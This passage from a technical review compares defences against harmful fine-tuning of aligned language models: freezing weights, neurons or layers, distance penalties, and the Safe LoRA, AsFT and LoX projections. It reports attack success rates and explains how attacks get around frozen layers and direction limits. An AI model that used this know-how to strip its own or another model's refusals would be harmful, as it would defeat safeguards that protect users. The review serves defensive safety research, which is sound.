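| Alpaca | HEx-PHI | 2.4 | 18.4 | 12.1 | 7.9 |
| Dolly | AdvBench | 0.2 | 11.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Dolly | HEx-PHI | 2.4 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 13.9 |

Both freezes helped in every comparison. With Dolly, most of the benefit came from the first 7% of units, and freezing ten times as many added little. The researchers also trained the frozen models for twice as many passes through the data, so that their final training loss was no higher than the unfrozen model's. The frozen models therefore did not keep their refusals merely by learning less of the new task.

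The effect was smaller in Llama-3-8B, where the researchers also kept the first 12 layers fixed. After training on Alpaca, the ASR on HEx-PHI was 33.9% without the neuron freeze, 30.7% with the smaller freeze and 30.3% with the larger one. After training on Dolly, the corresponding rates were 60.0%, 51.8% and 42.1%.

This experiment also had no matched control. The researchers instead compared their method with LoRA and two other techniques that train few parameters. Models trained with LoRA gave more harmful answers than fully fine-tuned ones, so the researchers argue that leaving most of a model untrained is not enough to protect it. But LoRA is a poor substitute for a random freeze, because its update can change every entry of the matrices it applies to. The LoRA result for Alpaca also came from an earlier study, which may have used different settings. Freezing a random 7% of the neurons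 would have been a simpler and much stronger test.

### Training only the lowest-ranked weights

Qi and colleagues froze a much larger share of the weights, about 90% in their experiments. Their method, Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), ranks weights by ESI, freezes the safety-critical ones, and trains those with the lowest scores. In an 8-billion-weight model, the remaining 10% is still about 800 million weights, far more than a typical LoRA adapter has.

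They trained three aligned models for 1,000 steps on news classification, medical questions or GSM8K mathematics problems. As a matched control, they trained a random 10% of the weights instead. The table shows the news classification results as percentages. GPT-4o was the judge for the ASR.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Random 10% trained | Lowest-ranked 10% trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
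| Llama-3-8B | HarmBench ASR | 15.0 | 25.4 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | WildJailbreak ASR | 30.5 | 46.8 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Task accuracy | 78.0 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench ASR | 32.0 | 42.3 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak ASR | 58.0 | 74.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Task accuracy | 79.6 | 90.1 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench ASR | 13.0 | 22.6 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak ASR | 36.0 | 51.9 | 37.9 |
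| Qwen2.5-14B | Task accuracy | 83.9 | 91.9 | 92.5 |

This is the best evidence that the choice of frozen weights can matter. Both versions had 90% of their weights frozen and learned the task about equally well, but only the version whose frozen weights were chosen at random lost much of its safety. Freezing most of a model therefore doesn't explain SPA's result by itself. Qi and colleagues describe the loss of safety with SPA as within 1%. That is roughly right for HarmBench, where the loss was between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, but on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, it was between 1.7 and 2.0 points.

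A second baseline suggests that the ranking method also matters. RSN-Tune, an earlier technique based on safety neurons, left the same number of weights trainable. With it, Llama's ASR still rose to 23.9% on HarmBench and 44.9% on WildJailbreak after fine-tuning on the news task, only slightly better than with random selection. A developer therefore can't assume that every plausible safety score will identify useful weights to freeze.

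SPA should work at first because it trains weights for which the safety rating's gradient tends to be small, so moderate changes to them should have little effect on the rating. This is guaranteed only near the starting point, since the gradients can grow as the weights move. Ordinary task data also does not particularly push the weights in a harmful direction. Harmful examples would push them towards compliance at every step, but Qi and colleagues did not test SPA on such examples.

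They also ran the opposite experiment, starting from base models and training only the top-ranked 1% of weights on safety examples for 100 steps. In one set of runs, Llama-3-8B's attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 41.2% to 5.2%, compared with 32.7% when they trained a random 1%. In another comparison, even training a random 5% left the rate above 20%. Training the top-ranked weights can thus change refusal much faster than training an equal number of others. Freezing them should force an attack to use weights that change refusal more slowly, as the formula for the number of steps assumes.

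In the SPA results, training a random 10% of the weights always raised the ASR on HarmBench by 8.8 to 11.4 points across three models and three tasks. This uniformity is surprising because other researchers have found that the damage from ordinary data depends heavily on the dataset, so an independent replication would be useful. Qi and colleagues also don't report results for training all the weights on these tasks, which makes it hard to judge how much damage there was to prevent.

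### Attack strength and the learning rate

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome:

| | Wei and colleagues | Poppi and colleagues | Neuron freeze | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2-7B-chat | Qwen-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and 14B |
| Training data and dose | 10 to 100 Alpaca examples | 100 harmful examples | Alpaca or Dolly | 1,000 steps on news, medical or mathematics data |
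| What was frozen | top-ranked 10–67% of weights | 9% or 20% of weights | about 7% or 72% of neurons and channels | all but the lowest-ranked 10% of weights |
| Judge | refusal phrases | Llama-Guard-3 and Llama-3.1-405B | refusal phrases, Llama Guard and GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Matched random control | no | no | no | yes |
| Protection | only with 10 examples | little sign of any | partial | nearly complete |

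Wei and colleagues and the researchers who froze neurons all fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca but got different results, so the kind of data can't explain the disagreement by itself. Freezing whole neurons instead of scattered weights might explain some of the difference, since whole neurons are harder to work around.

A bigger difference is how much the attack weakened the unfrozen model. Both experiments measured ASR on AdvBench by refusal phrases. Wei and colleagues' unfrozen model had an ASR of 94% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, while the unfrozen model in the neuron experiment had an ASR of only 5.3% after Alpaca training. The neuron freeze therefore had to prevent a rise of only about five points, while Wei and colleagues' freeze was tested against an attack that removed nearly all refusals.

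In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) report a third figure, an ASR of 18.5% after training on 49,800 Alpaca examples, again measured using refusal phrases. They used about 500 times as many examples as Wei and colleagues did at most, but the ASR was less than a fifth as high. The number of examples clearly doesn't explain the difference. The training settings are a more likely cause, although differences in the test prompts could also contribute.

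Kim and colleagues tested those settings by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on Dolly with different learning rates, batch sizes (the number of examples used for each step) and amounts of gradient accumulation, which combines several batches before updating the weights. With slower settings, they trained for more passes through the data so that the model would still learn the task. They lowered the ASR from 15.96% to 4.62% by choosing better settings, without freezing any weights or adding safety data. The score on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, stayed about the same.

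That is a reduction of about 71%. The smaller neuron freeze, on the same model and dataset, lowered the ASR on AdvBench by about 69%, from 11.9% to 3.7%. Since changing the training settings alone can lower the ASR about as much, the neuron experiment is weak evidence that the frozen neurons were special. A freeze and a lower learning rate may work for the same reason, because both reduce how far each step moves the model.

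Kim and colleagues suggest that large, noisy steps carry the model out of a "safety basin", a region around the aligned weights where the model still refuses harmful requests. If so, modestly reducing how far the weights move could make a large difference inside the basin, but might make none against an attack that goes far beyond it. This would fit the results of Wei and colleagues, whose freeze reduced the ASR after ten examples but barely affected it after 100.

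A direct comparison would require training an unfrozen model at a lower learning rate until it had learned the task as well as the frozen one. Poppi and colleagues used a rate of 0.00002, and Wei and colleagues took their set-up from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, but neither group tested whether changing the rate changed the effect of freezing. This objection applies less to the SPA result, because the learning rate can't explain the gap between SPA and the random control if Qi and colleagues used the same settings for both.

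The dataset matters too, even when all the data is harmless. After fine-tuning with no weights frozen on ORCA, another collection of instructions and answers, Kim and colleagues measured an ASR of 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. A freeze tested only on ORCA would have appeared to preserve refusals even if it had no effect, so any claim that a freeze preserved them needs to be compared with the unfrozen result.

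Of these experiments, only Poppi and colleagues' used harmful training data, and they froze at most a fifth of the weights. Freezing 90%, as SPA does, might delay an attack longer. If the remaining 10% carried 1% of the squared gradient, the first-order formula predicts that an attack would need about 100 times as many steps. An attack that normally takes one pass through 100 examples would then take the equivalent of one pass through 10,000, which is still a small job for anyone who controls the training. A delay of that size would be more useful to a fine-tuning service, which could cap the learning rate and the number of steps.

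## Freezing whole layers during a harmful fine-tune

Freezing a whole layer, like freezing a whole neuron, stops training from making up for a frozen weight by changing others in the same row. The frozen layer still produces the same output for any given input, so an attack can only change the model's behavior by changing other layers.

### A band of middle layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), Li, Yao and colleagues proposed freezing a short band of middle layers. Baek, in seminar slides of the same title, explains how they found the band in four small chat models. They first ran pairs of requests through each model and measured the cosine similarity of the internal vectors at the final position in each layer. In the middle layers, the similarity for pairs of ordinary requests began to differ clearly from the similarity for pairs that mixed an ordinary request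 with a malicious one. The base models did not show this pattern, so Li and colleagues concluded that alignment training produces these "safety layers".

Lee and colleagues' probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well in base models as in aligned ones, so alignment may only have enlarged a difference that was already there. A probe can find a distinction that takes up only a small part of the vectors, but cosine similarity can miss it because it compares whole vectors.

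Li and colleagues set the edges of the band by measuring over-refusal, the tendency of aligned models to refuse harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. They multiplied the weights of a candidate band by a factor above 1 and counted these refusals, then widened the band one layer at a time. Over-refusal should increase if the added layer contributes to safety, while amplifying a layer that doesn't should dilute the effect. This test measures how strongly the layers influence refusal in the intact model, but an attack might not need to change them.

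Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with only the band frozen, and found that this preserved much more safety than full fine-tuning. Baek says they tested this with ordinary data, two kinds of disguised attack and openly harmful data, but Lee and colleagues say they tested it only with ordinary instructions and backdoors, in which a hidden trigger sets off the harmful behaviour.

Lee and colleagues ran the harmful test themselves, with 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They used the same four models and froze the published bands. As a matched control, they did separate runs with an equally wide band frozen higher in the network. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which changed the selection and order of the training examples. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage of AdvBench requests that each model refused in a coherent answer.

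| Model | Frozen layers | Before attack | No freeze | Published band | Control band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6–12 of 32 | 98–100 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6–14 of 32 | 99–100 | 1–13 | 0–10 | 5–14 |
| Gemma-2B | 6–11 of 18 | 93–97 | 1–9 | 12–19 | 4–15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 of 32 | 99–100 | 1 | 1–5 | 0–3 |

The freeze made almost no difference. Even Gemma, where the freeze helped most, answered more than four fifths of the requests without refusing, and freezing the control band worked better in one of the three runs. Ordinary training on the remaining layers was enough to get around the freeze.

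### Finding where refusal returns

These results might only mean that Li and colleagues froze the wrong layers. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the right ones by attacking a model and then finding how much of it they had to restore. They used six aligned models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3-8B, which share a base model; OLMo-2 in 7- and 13-billion-weight versions; Qwen2.5-14B; and Yi-1.5-9B. A seventh model, Mistral-7B, refused less than a fifth of harmful requests before any attack, too few to study.

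The attack trained LoRA adapters on the attention matrices with 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples. Lee and colleagues then ran the original and attacked models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the attacked model's internal vectors with the original model's, then ran the attacked model's remaining layers as usual. They did this for the whole request and again for each token of the answer. They added each token the patched model generated to both models' inputs, so the text stayed the same.

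A patch at layer 15 cancels everything the attack did in layers 0 to 15 and leaves its changes to the later layers in place. If the model refuses again, the later changes aren't enough on their own to prevent refusal. Lee and colleagues define the recovery depth as the shallowest tested layer at which a patch restores at least half as many refusals as a patch at the last layer.

Recovery rose abruptly with the depth of the patched layer. In Llama after 100 examples, patching layer 12 restored refusal on 0–5% of requests, layer 15 on 77–91% and layer 18 on 90–93%. Layer 15 is also the last of the few consecutive layers where Orgad and colleagues could remove this model's refusals by deleting weights, so two quite different methods point to the same part of the network.

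To test whether inserting any foreign vectors would make a model give a stock refusal, Lee and colleagues inserted vectors from a harmless request, and refusals never exceeded 10%. Vectors from a different harmful request restored about half the refusals in the middle layers and nearly all at layer 27. The inserted vectors therefore carry information about the harmfulness of the request, and in the middle layers some of that information is specific to the particular request.

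The attacked models could also still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the attacked ones. Across six models, four depths and three runs, the AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, and in 67 of the 72 cases it beat that of a classifier that used only the words in the request. But with their original cut-offs, the probes were at most 60% accurate in 49 of the cases. Harmful requests still tended to score higher than harmless ones, but all the scores had shifted. If refusal depends on something like a fixed threshold, such a shift could switch it off without destroying the information it relies on.

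### Freezing everything up to the recovery depth

Since undoing the changes up to some depth brought refusal back in the patching experiments, preventing those changes should preserve it. To test this defence, Lee and colleagues froze every layer from the first up to about the recovery depth and repeated the attack on the remaining layers.

This freeze is stricter than Li and colleagues' because it leaves no trainable layers below the frozen ones, so for any given text the last frozen layer outputs the same vectors as in the original model. The matched control froze the same number of layers, counted from the other end of the network. The table shows the results after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, again as percentages over three runs, with Llama-Guard judging which answers were unsafe.

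| Model | Frozen layers | Refusals with freeze | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, freeze | Unsafe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 96–97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 | 89–92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 | 84–88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 89–96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 77–89 |
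| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 | 92–97 |

Before the attack, the models refused 91–100% of the requests. After it, none refused more than 3% even with the freeze, which was no better than without it. Refusals also fell to 0–1% when Lee and colleagues repeated the Llama attack with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. The frozen model's final training loss was 0.14–0.16, compared with 0.13–0.17 for the unfrozen one, so the freeze barely hindered it from learning the harmful data.

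The freeze looks more effective when measured by unsafe answers. In OLMo-2-13B, it cut the share of answers that Llama-Guard rated unsafe from about nine in ten to between a quarter and two thirds, while the control had no effect. Across all six models, the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe rose from 7% to 30% with the freeze.

Only one of these 535 answers was degenerate by Lee and colleagues' tests. The median length was 55 words, and two thirds contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. Typically the model restated the request and then commented on it, for example by calling the proposed act illegal. The freeze therefore preserved some reluctance, although the usual refusal wording disappeared. The benefit was modest, though, because at least 49% of the answers were still unsafe in five of the six models, and about 90% were unsafe in Llama.

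### How the attack gets around the freeze

Lee and colleagues repeated the patching on the models that had been attacked with layers frozen. In Llama, the recovery depth moved from layer 15 to layers 27–28, ten layers above the last frozen one. Patching layers 18, 21 or 24 restored almost nothing.

Some upward movement in the recovery depth is inevitable, because the frozen layers already match the original model's and patching them changes nothing. If the attack succeeds, the recovery depth has to be above them, so the informative result is how far it moves. When Lee and colleagues froze only layers 0–5 of Llama, the recovery depth stayed at 15, and with layers 0–11 frozen it was 15–18. It rose to 29–30 with layers 0–23 frozen, and to 30 or beyond with layers 0–27 frozen. The jump came when the freeze covered layer 15, which suggests that training tends to do its damage there when that layer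 is free to change.

They also copied vectors in the opposite direction, from the attacked Llama into the original model. Doing this at layers 28, 30 and 31 cut refusals from 93–95% to zero. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusals at 70–85%, so the late layers of the attacked model do carry the damage.

The evidence for relocation is weaker in the other five models. The recovery depth moved from 15 to 17 in Tulu, from 19 to 22–23 in OLMo-2-13B, from 31 to between 35 and 40 in Qwen, and from 36–40 to 43 in Yi. In OLMo-2-7B it was 15–18 before and 18 after. These shifts are mostly small. For OLMo-2-7B and Yi, the freeze also stopped one or two layers short of the recovery depth in some of the unfrozen runs, so it may have covered slightly too few layers. Llama is the clearest case because its freeze extended past the recovery depth in every run.

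The attack without freezing had also changed Llama's upper layers, but a patch at layer 15 still restored refusal. Under the freeze, training changed the upper layers further, until they could suppress refusal without changes to the layers below. As Lee and colleagues extended the freeze, the total size of the attack's weight change fell to 55% of its original value, but the average change in each unfrozen matrix rose to 157%. Patching shows where one particular attack did its damage, but a defender needs to know every place where an attack could do damage.

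Late layers are a workable target because the refusal signal has to pass through them. Lee and colleagues found a direction in the original models' internal vectors that refusal depends on, and erasing it at the final layer alone stopped refusals. The last point at which each model adds to this direction was above the recovery depth in two models and below it in two others, so the recovery depth doesn't mark where the original model forms its refusal.

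### Small doses and accidental contamination

The freeze did work against weaker attacks. Lee and colleagues tested it on each model with a low dose of harmful fine-tuning that still removed most refusals when nothing was frozen. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

| Model | Harmful examples | No freeze | Freeze | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5 | 91–96 | 16–24 |
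| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18 | 95–98 | 30–50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5 | 21–52 | 1–5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2 | 33–60 | 26–35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13 | 85–93 | 80–87 |

OLMo-2-13B is missing because five or ten examples did not remove its refusals even without a freeze. In Llama, the protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. Wei and colleagues froze individual weights and found a similar pattern, with some benefit at ten examples and hardly any at 100.

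At these doses, the position of the frozen layers clearly matters in Llama, OLMo-2-7B and Tulu. Both freezes leave the same number of layers trainable, but freezing the early layers preserves far more refusals than freezing the late ones. The comparison is not very informative for Yi, because each freeze covers 40 of its 48 layers and the two share 32.

But the control only compares an early block with a late one, so it does not show that the recovery depth is the right place to stop freezing. Freezing early layers may help because a change there alters the input to every later layer. Freezing layers 0–11 or 0–23 of Llama might have worked as well at five examples, but Lee and colleagues varied the boundary only at 100, where every freeze failed.

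The low-dose result is most relevant to a customer who unknowingly uploads harmful data. To imitate this case, Lee and colleagues trained Llama on sets of 100 examples, most of them harmless. The table again shows the percentage of requests refused.

| Harmful share | No freeze | Layers 0–17 frozen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10 | 74–92 | 2–6 |
| 15% | 0–2 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| 35% | 0–2 | 0–4 | 0–2 |

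When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, freezing preserved most refusals and kept unsafe answers to 8–16%, compared with 78–94% when nothing was frozen. Lee and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted reference answers to new harmless tasks, and the frozen model improved nearly nine tenths as much as the unfrozen one.

The result at 5% harmful data may not extend to datasets of realistic size. Every training set had 100 examples, so 5% meant five harmful ones, the same number that the freeze withstood when the data was entirely harmful. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, a customer's dataset of 10,000 examples, 1% of them harmful, would contain 100 harmful ones, well past the point where the freeze failed. The harmless examples in a set that large might counteract some of the damage, but this experiment can't show whether they would. An attacker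 who chooses the mixture can also include more harmful examples.

### Leaving only a few layers trainable

A defender could freeze nearly all the layers instead of trying to find the right ones to freeze. Lee and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with only the last one or two layers trainable. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Refusals, one layer trainable | Unsafe | Refusals, two layers trainable | Unsafe |
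|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–3 | 45–62 | 0–1 | 63–71 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–4 | 51–61 | 1–4 | 8–20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7–10 | 0–3 | 6–13 | 0–3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 6–11 | 29–59 | 1–6 | 39–64 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 66–73 | 3–5 | 33–50 | 10–17 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 90–96 | 0 | 71–78 | 0–1 |

In Llama, adapters on the attention matrices of a single layer removed practically all refusals. At the size Lee and colleagues used, these adapters have about 426,000 trainable numbers, equal to 0.005% of the model's weight count. This is evidence against protecting refusal by freezing a large share of a model. Freezing 31 of 32 layers did reduce the harm, from nearly all of Llama's answers being unsafe to about half.

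The attack on Qwen succeeded on about nine requests in ten when judged by refusal phrases, but almost completely failed when judged by Llama-Guard. Oddly, training two layers of Tulu produced far fewer unsafe answers than training one. Both results suggest that training only the last layers often removes the wording of a refusal without reliably producing the harmful content.

The two OLMo models are the real exceptions. They kept many or most of their refusals, and OLMo-2-13B with one trainable layer gave no unsafe answers in any run. The number of trainable layers does not explain this, because when Lee and colleagues trained the first two layers of OLMo-2-13B instead of the last two, refusals fell to 1–3% and unsafe answers rose to 73–86%. It is unclear why the model's last layers resist when Llama's do not. Training on more examples might also overcome them, since Lee and colleagues used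 at most 100.

With only the first four layers trainable, refusals fell to 0–32% and unsafe answers rose to 50–95% across all the models. This probably explains why Li and colleagues' bands failed, since they start at layer 6 or layer 11 and leave the earliest layers trainable. The attack can alter the input to the "safety layers", which still process it as before. Extending the band down to the first layer doesn't solve the problem either. With only the last four layers trainable, the attack still removed most refusals in five models, though not in OLMo-2-13B, which kept 57–69%.

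Lee and colleagues used one harmful dataset and one training objective, so the defences that succeeded might fail against a different attack. This limitation hardly weakens their negative findings, because a single working attack is enough to defeat a defence.

### The same gap in factual knowledge

Research on editing facts in language models had already given a reason to doubt that locating a behaviour shows where to intervene. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing, a method that closely resembles Lee and colleagues' patching. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer completes the sentence correctly, then restores the original internal vectors at a few layers and measures how much the probability of the right answer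 recovers. In one example, noise on the words "Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

They next replaced each fact with a false one by editing the MLP down matrix of a single layer, and repeated this at different layers. The edits did not work best in the layers where tracing gave the strongest signal, as they should have if tracing had found the place to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, a common choice for such edits, the edits were slightly less successful when the tracing signal was stronger.

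Hase and colleagues also tested strengthening a fact, forcing the model to recall it despite the noise, and erasing it, which might seem more likely to depend on where the fact is stored. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They think this is because many layers could store a fact, even if only some happen to, and an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others.

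Causal tracing may find the wrong place. This is hard to test because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, and comparing location methods only shows whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for removing knowledge from models, avoids the problem by fixing which weights will hold the information before training. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) also describes a controlled experiment in which a method accurately identified the injected component, but knowing the location did not predict the better place to intervene. Poor location methods therefore can't be the whole explanation.

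This is a bigger problem for someone defending a model's refusals than for someone editing a fact, who needs only one layer where the edit works. In GPT-J, nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tried was suitable. A defender has to block every place where an attack would work, and in most of the models that Lee and colleagues tested, these include both ends of the network.

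## Restricting how far and in which direction weights move

Freezing limits which weights an attack can change. A fine-tuning service could instead leave every weight trainable and restrict the overall update, either by keeping the weights close to their aligned values or by letting them move only in certain directions. Both approaches depend on refusal surviving within some region around the aligned weights, like the "safety basin" that Kim and colleagues suggested.

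### Limiting the distance

The distance between two models is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether keeping the distance between the aligned and fine-tuned models small protects refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples for 600 steps, with a penalty in the training loss for moving away from the aligned weights. A moderation model then rated the answers to 1,000 new harmful requests.

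Between steps 60 and 600, the distance went from 0.90 to 0.88, while the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. Unrestricted training on 500 harmless examples of sentiment classification moved the model by more than 2, over twice as far from the aligned weights as the harmful model.

Weights can keep changing while their distance from a starting point stays the same. In two dimensions, the points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both 0.9 from the origin but about 1.27 from each other. With billions of weights, there is far more room to move in this way. Lu and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy, meaning that many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. The 500 examples determine perhaps tens of thousands of word choices, and the model has 8 billion weights to fit them with, so some settings that fit are likely to be close to the aligned model.

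The penalty set no hard limit on distance. It added less than 0.01 to the loss at a distance of 0.9, and a stronger penalty might have slowed the attack. The test therefore shows that distance is a poor guide to harm, but it doesn't show that every limit would fail. However, a cap would have to be below 0.88 to stop this attack, and harmless training moved the model more than twice that far, so such a cap would probably interfere with customers' own tasks.

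Penalising changes in the model's internal vectors did not work either. Between steps 120 and 480, the average change in these vectors stayed at about 35, while the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%.

### Attacks in random directions

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a harmful update has to follow particular directions. They restricted each matrix's update to the form baᵀ, where a is a fixed list of random numbers and only b is trainable. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that leaves 4,096 trainable numbers out of 16.8 million. They ran the attack with eight random choices of a, and each time more than 65% of the answers became harmful.

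Lu and colleagues present the eight updates' cosine similarities, which were below 0.01, as evidence of many independent routes to harm, but such low similarities were almost guaranteed. The cosine between two of these updates is the cosine between their b lists multiplied by the cosine between their a lists, and the a lists are random lists of 4,096 numbers, which nearly always have a cosine close to zero. The similarities would have been low even if the b lists were almost identical, in which case the attacks would have pushed each matrix's output in much the same direction. The success of all eight attacks is better evidence, because it means that blocking a few known harmful directions would leave many others open.

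Their own defence restricts what the model computes instead of how its weights move. It penalises any change in the vector that the last layer produces for a few known harmful requests. This vector determines the first word of the answer. On training sets with 10% harmful data, the defence cut the average share of harmful answers from 70.7% to 5.7%, compared with 52.5% for Lisa, an earlier defence that limits how far the weights move. The same penalty left 77% of answers harmful when applied at layer 2 and 56% at layer 30. Layers after the penalised one could presumably still undo the penalty's effect, much as later layers did when Lee and colleagues froze the early ones.

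### Projecting updates onto the alignment change

Hsu, Lin and Yu (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a restriction on direction. Their method edits a finished LoRA update so that more of it lies along directions that alignment training used. Write D for the fine-tuning update to one matrix, and ΔW for the alignment change as before. The steps are:

1. Compute the projection matrix C = ΔW(ΔWᵀΔW)⁻¹ΔWᵀ.
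2. Multiply D by C. The result, CD, is the part of D that can be built from the columns of ΔW.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between D and CD. If it is below a threshold, replace D with CD, and otherwise leave D alone.

A matrix with one input and two outputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose alignment training changed its two weights by ΔW = (0.06, 0.08). Then ΔWᵀΔW is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01, and C has the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Suppose fine-tuning then changes the weights by D = (0.10, −0.05). The projection is

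CD = (0.36 × 0.10 − 0.48 × 0.05, 0.48 × 0.10 − 0.64 × 0.05) = (0.012, 0.016)

CD is (0.012, 0.016), which points the same way as ΔW. The rest of the update, (0.088, −0.066), is at right angles to ΔW. The cosine similarity between D and CD is about 0.18, which is below a threshold of 0.35, so with that threshold the method would keep CD and discard the rest.

In practice, *Safe LoRA* uses a formula that is about 250 times faster to compute:

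C = ΔWΔWᵀ / ‖ΔW‖

In the example, the fast formula divides by 0.1 instead of 0.01, so the result is (0.0012, 0.0016), a tenth of the true projection. It therefore changes the size of an update as well as its direction, by an amount that depends on the size of ΔW.

The exact formula has a different problem. If the small matrix had a second input, ΔW would have a second column. Unless the two columns were proportional, they would span the whole plane, and C would leave every update unchanged. Real weight changes have nearly full rank, so when the weight matrix is square, an exact projection should remove almost nothing from the update. Yet *Safe LoRA* reports that the exact formula worked nearly as well as the fast one. Inverting ΔWᵀΔW is prone to large rounding errors, so perhaps the computed C was not a true projection. The fast formula does change updates even when ΔW has full rank, because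 it shrinks them much more along ΔW's weaker directions than along its stronger ones.

The table gives attack success rates as percentages, judged by refusal phrases.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 100 harmful examples | 3.0 | 95.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 harmful examples | 7.3 | 94.9 | 6.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 1,000 dialogue summaries, 100 harmful examples | 3.0 | 45.5 | 8.8 |
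| Llama-3-8B | 1,000 dialogue summaries, 100 harmful examples | 6.4 | 20.6 | 10.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | about 50,000 Alpaca examples | 3.0 | 86.7 | 6.7 |

The results for purely harmful data are less impressive than they look, because discarding the whole update would have worked just as well. With every adapted matrix projected, Llama-2 scored 6.34 on MT-Bench, almost the same as the original model's 6.31, so the projection may have removed nearly all of the update.

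The mixed data is a better test. Llama-2 needed projection in only seven of its 64 adapted matrices and kept nearly all of its improvement at summarising. Its summaries scored 49.8 for word overlap with reference summaries, compared with 50.7 without projection and 34 before fine-tuning. But the experiment had no control that shrank or deleted the updates to those seven matrices, so it doesn't show that the direction of ΔW mattered.

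### Penalising movement away from the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply a similar restriction during training. They add a penalty on the part of the update that Safe LoRA would discard:

loss = task loss + λ‖(I − C)D‖²

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves D unchanged, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the worked example, the penalised part is (0.088, −0.066) and the penalty is 0.0121λ.

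They argue that the safety basin is narrow. In three models, they could move the weights 13 to 67 times further along ΔW than along the direction of a harmful fine-tuning run before the model became unsafe. They also found that harmful updates were almost perpendicular to ΔW, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. Neither finding shows that perpendicular movement is generally dangerous. The first is expected because they chose a direction that removes refusals, and the second because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions.

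The defence nonetheless did well in their tests. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on four tasks, with harmful data making up 10% of each training set. The average share of unsafe answers was 35.5% without a defence, 14.5% with Safe LoRA and 6.9% with AsFT, which also had the best average task score. On news classification, AsFT cut the share of unsafe answers from 73.6% to 15.2% in Llama-3-8B and from 49.2% to 5.2% in Qwen-2-7B.

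As a control, Yang and colleagues penalised movement along ΔW instead, and the share of unsafe answers stayed high. This comparison is unfair because, if harmful updates are nearly perpendicular to ΔW, the control restricts almost none of the update while AsFT's penalty restricts almost all of it. A better control would penalise the size of the whole update. Lisa comes closest to this among the defences they tested, and it left 10.8% of answers unsafe, so limiting the update's size may account for much of AsFT's benefit.

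Safe LoRA and AsFT also fail to block an update that reverses the alignment change. In the worked example, this update would be (−0.06, −0.08), and it would turn the aligned model back into the base model. Because it lies along ΔW, Safe LoRA would leave it unchanged and AsFT's penalty would be zero. Staying on the line through ΔW is therefore not enough to preserve refusal, although fine-tuning on harmful examples doesn't seem to produce updates like this.

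### Strengthening the alignment change before release

LoX, from Perin and colleagues, takes account of which way ΔW points. It moves the model further in the direction that alignment training had already moved it:

W_LoX = W₀ + ΔW + α UₖUₖᵀΔW

As before, W₀ is the base matrix and UₖUₖᵀ keeps only the k strongest directions. Setting α to 1.25 makes those directions 2.25 times as strong, so the alignment change in the worked example would grow from (0.06, 0.08) to (0.135, 0.18).

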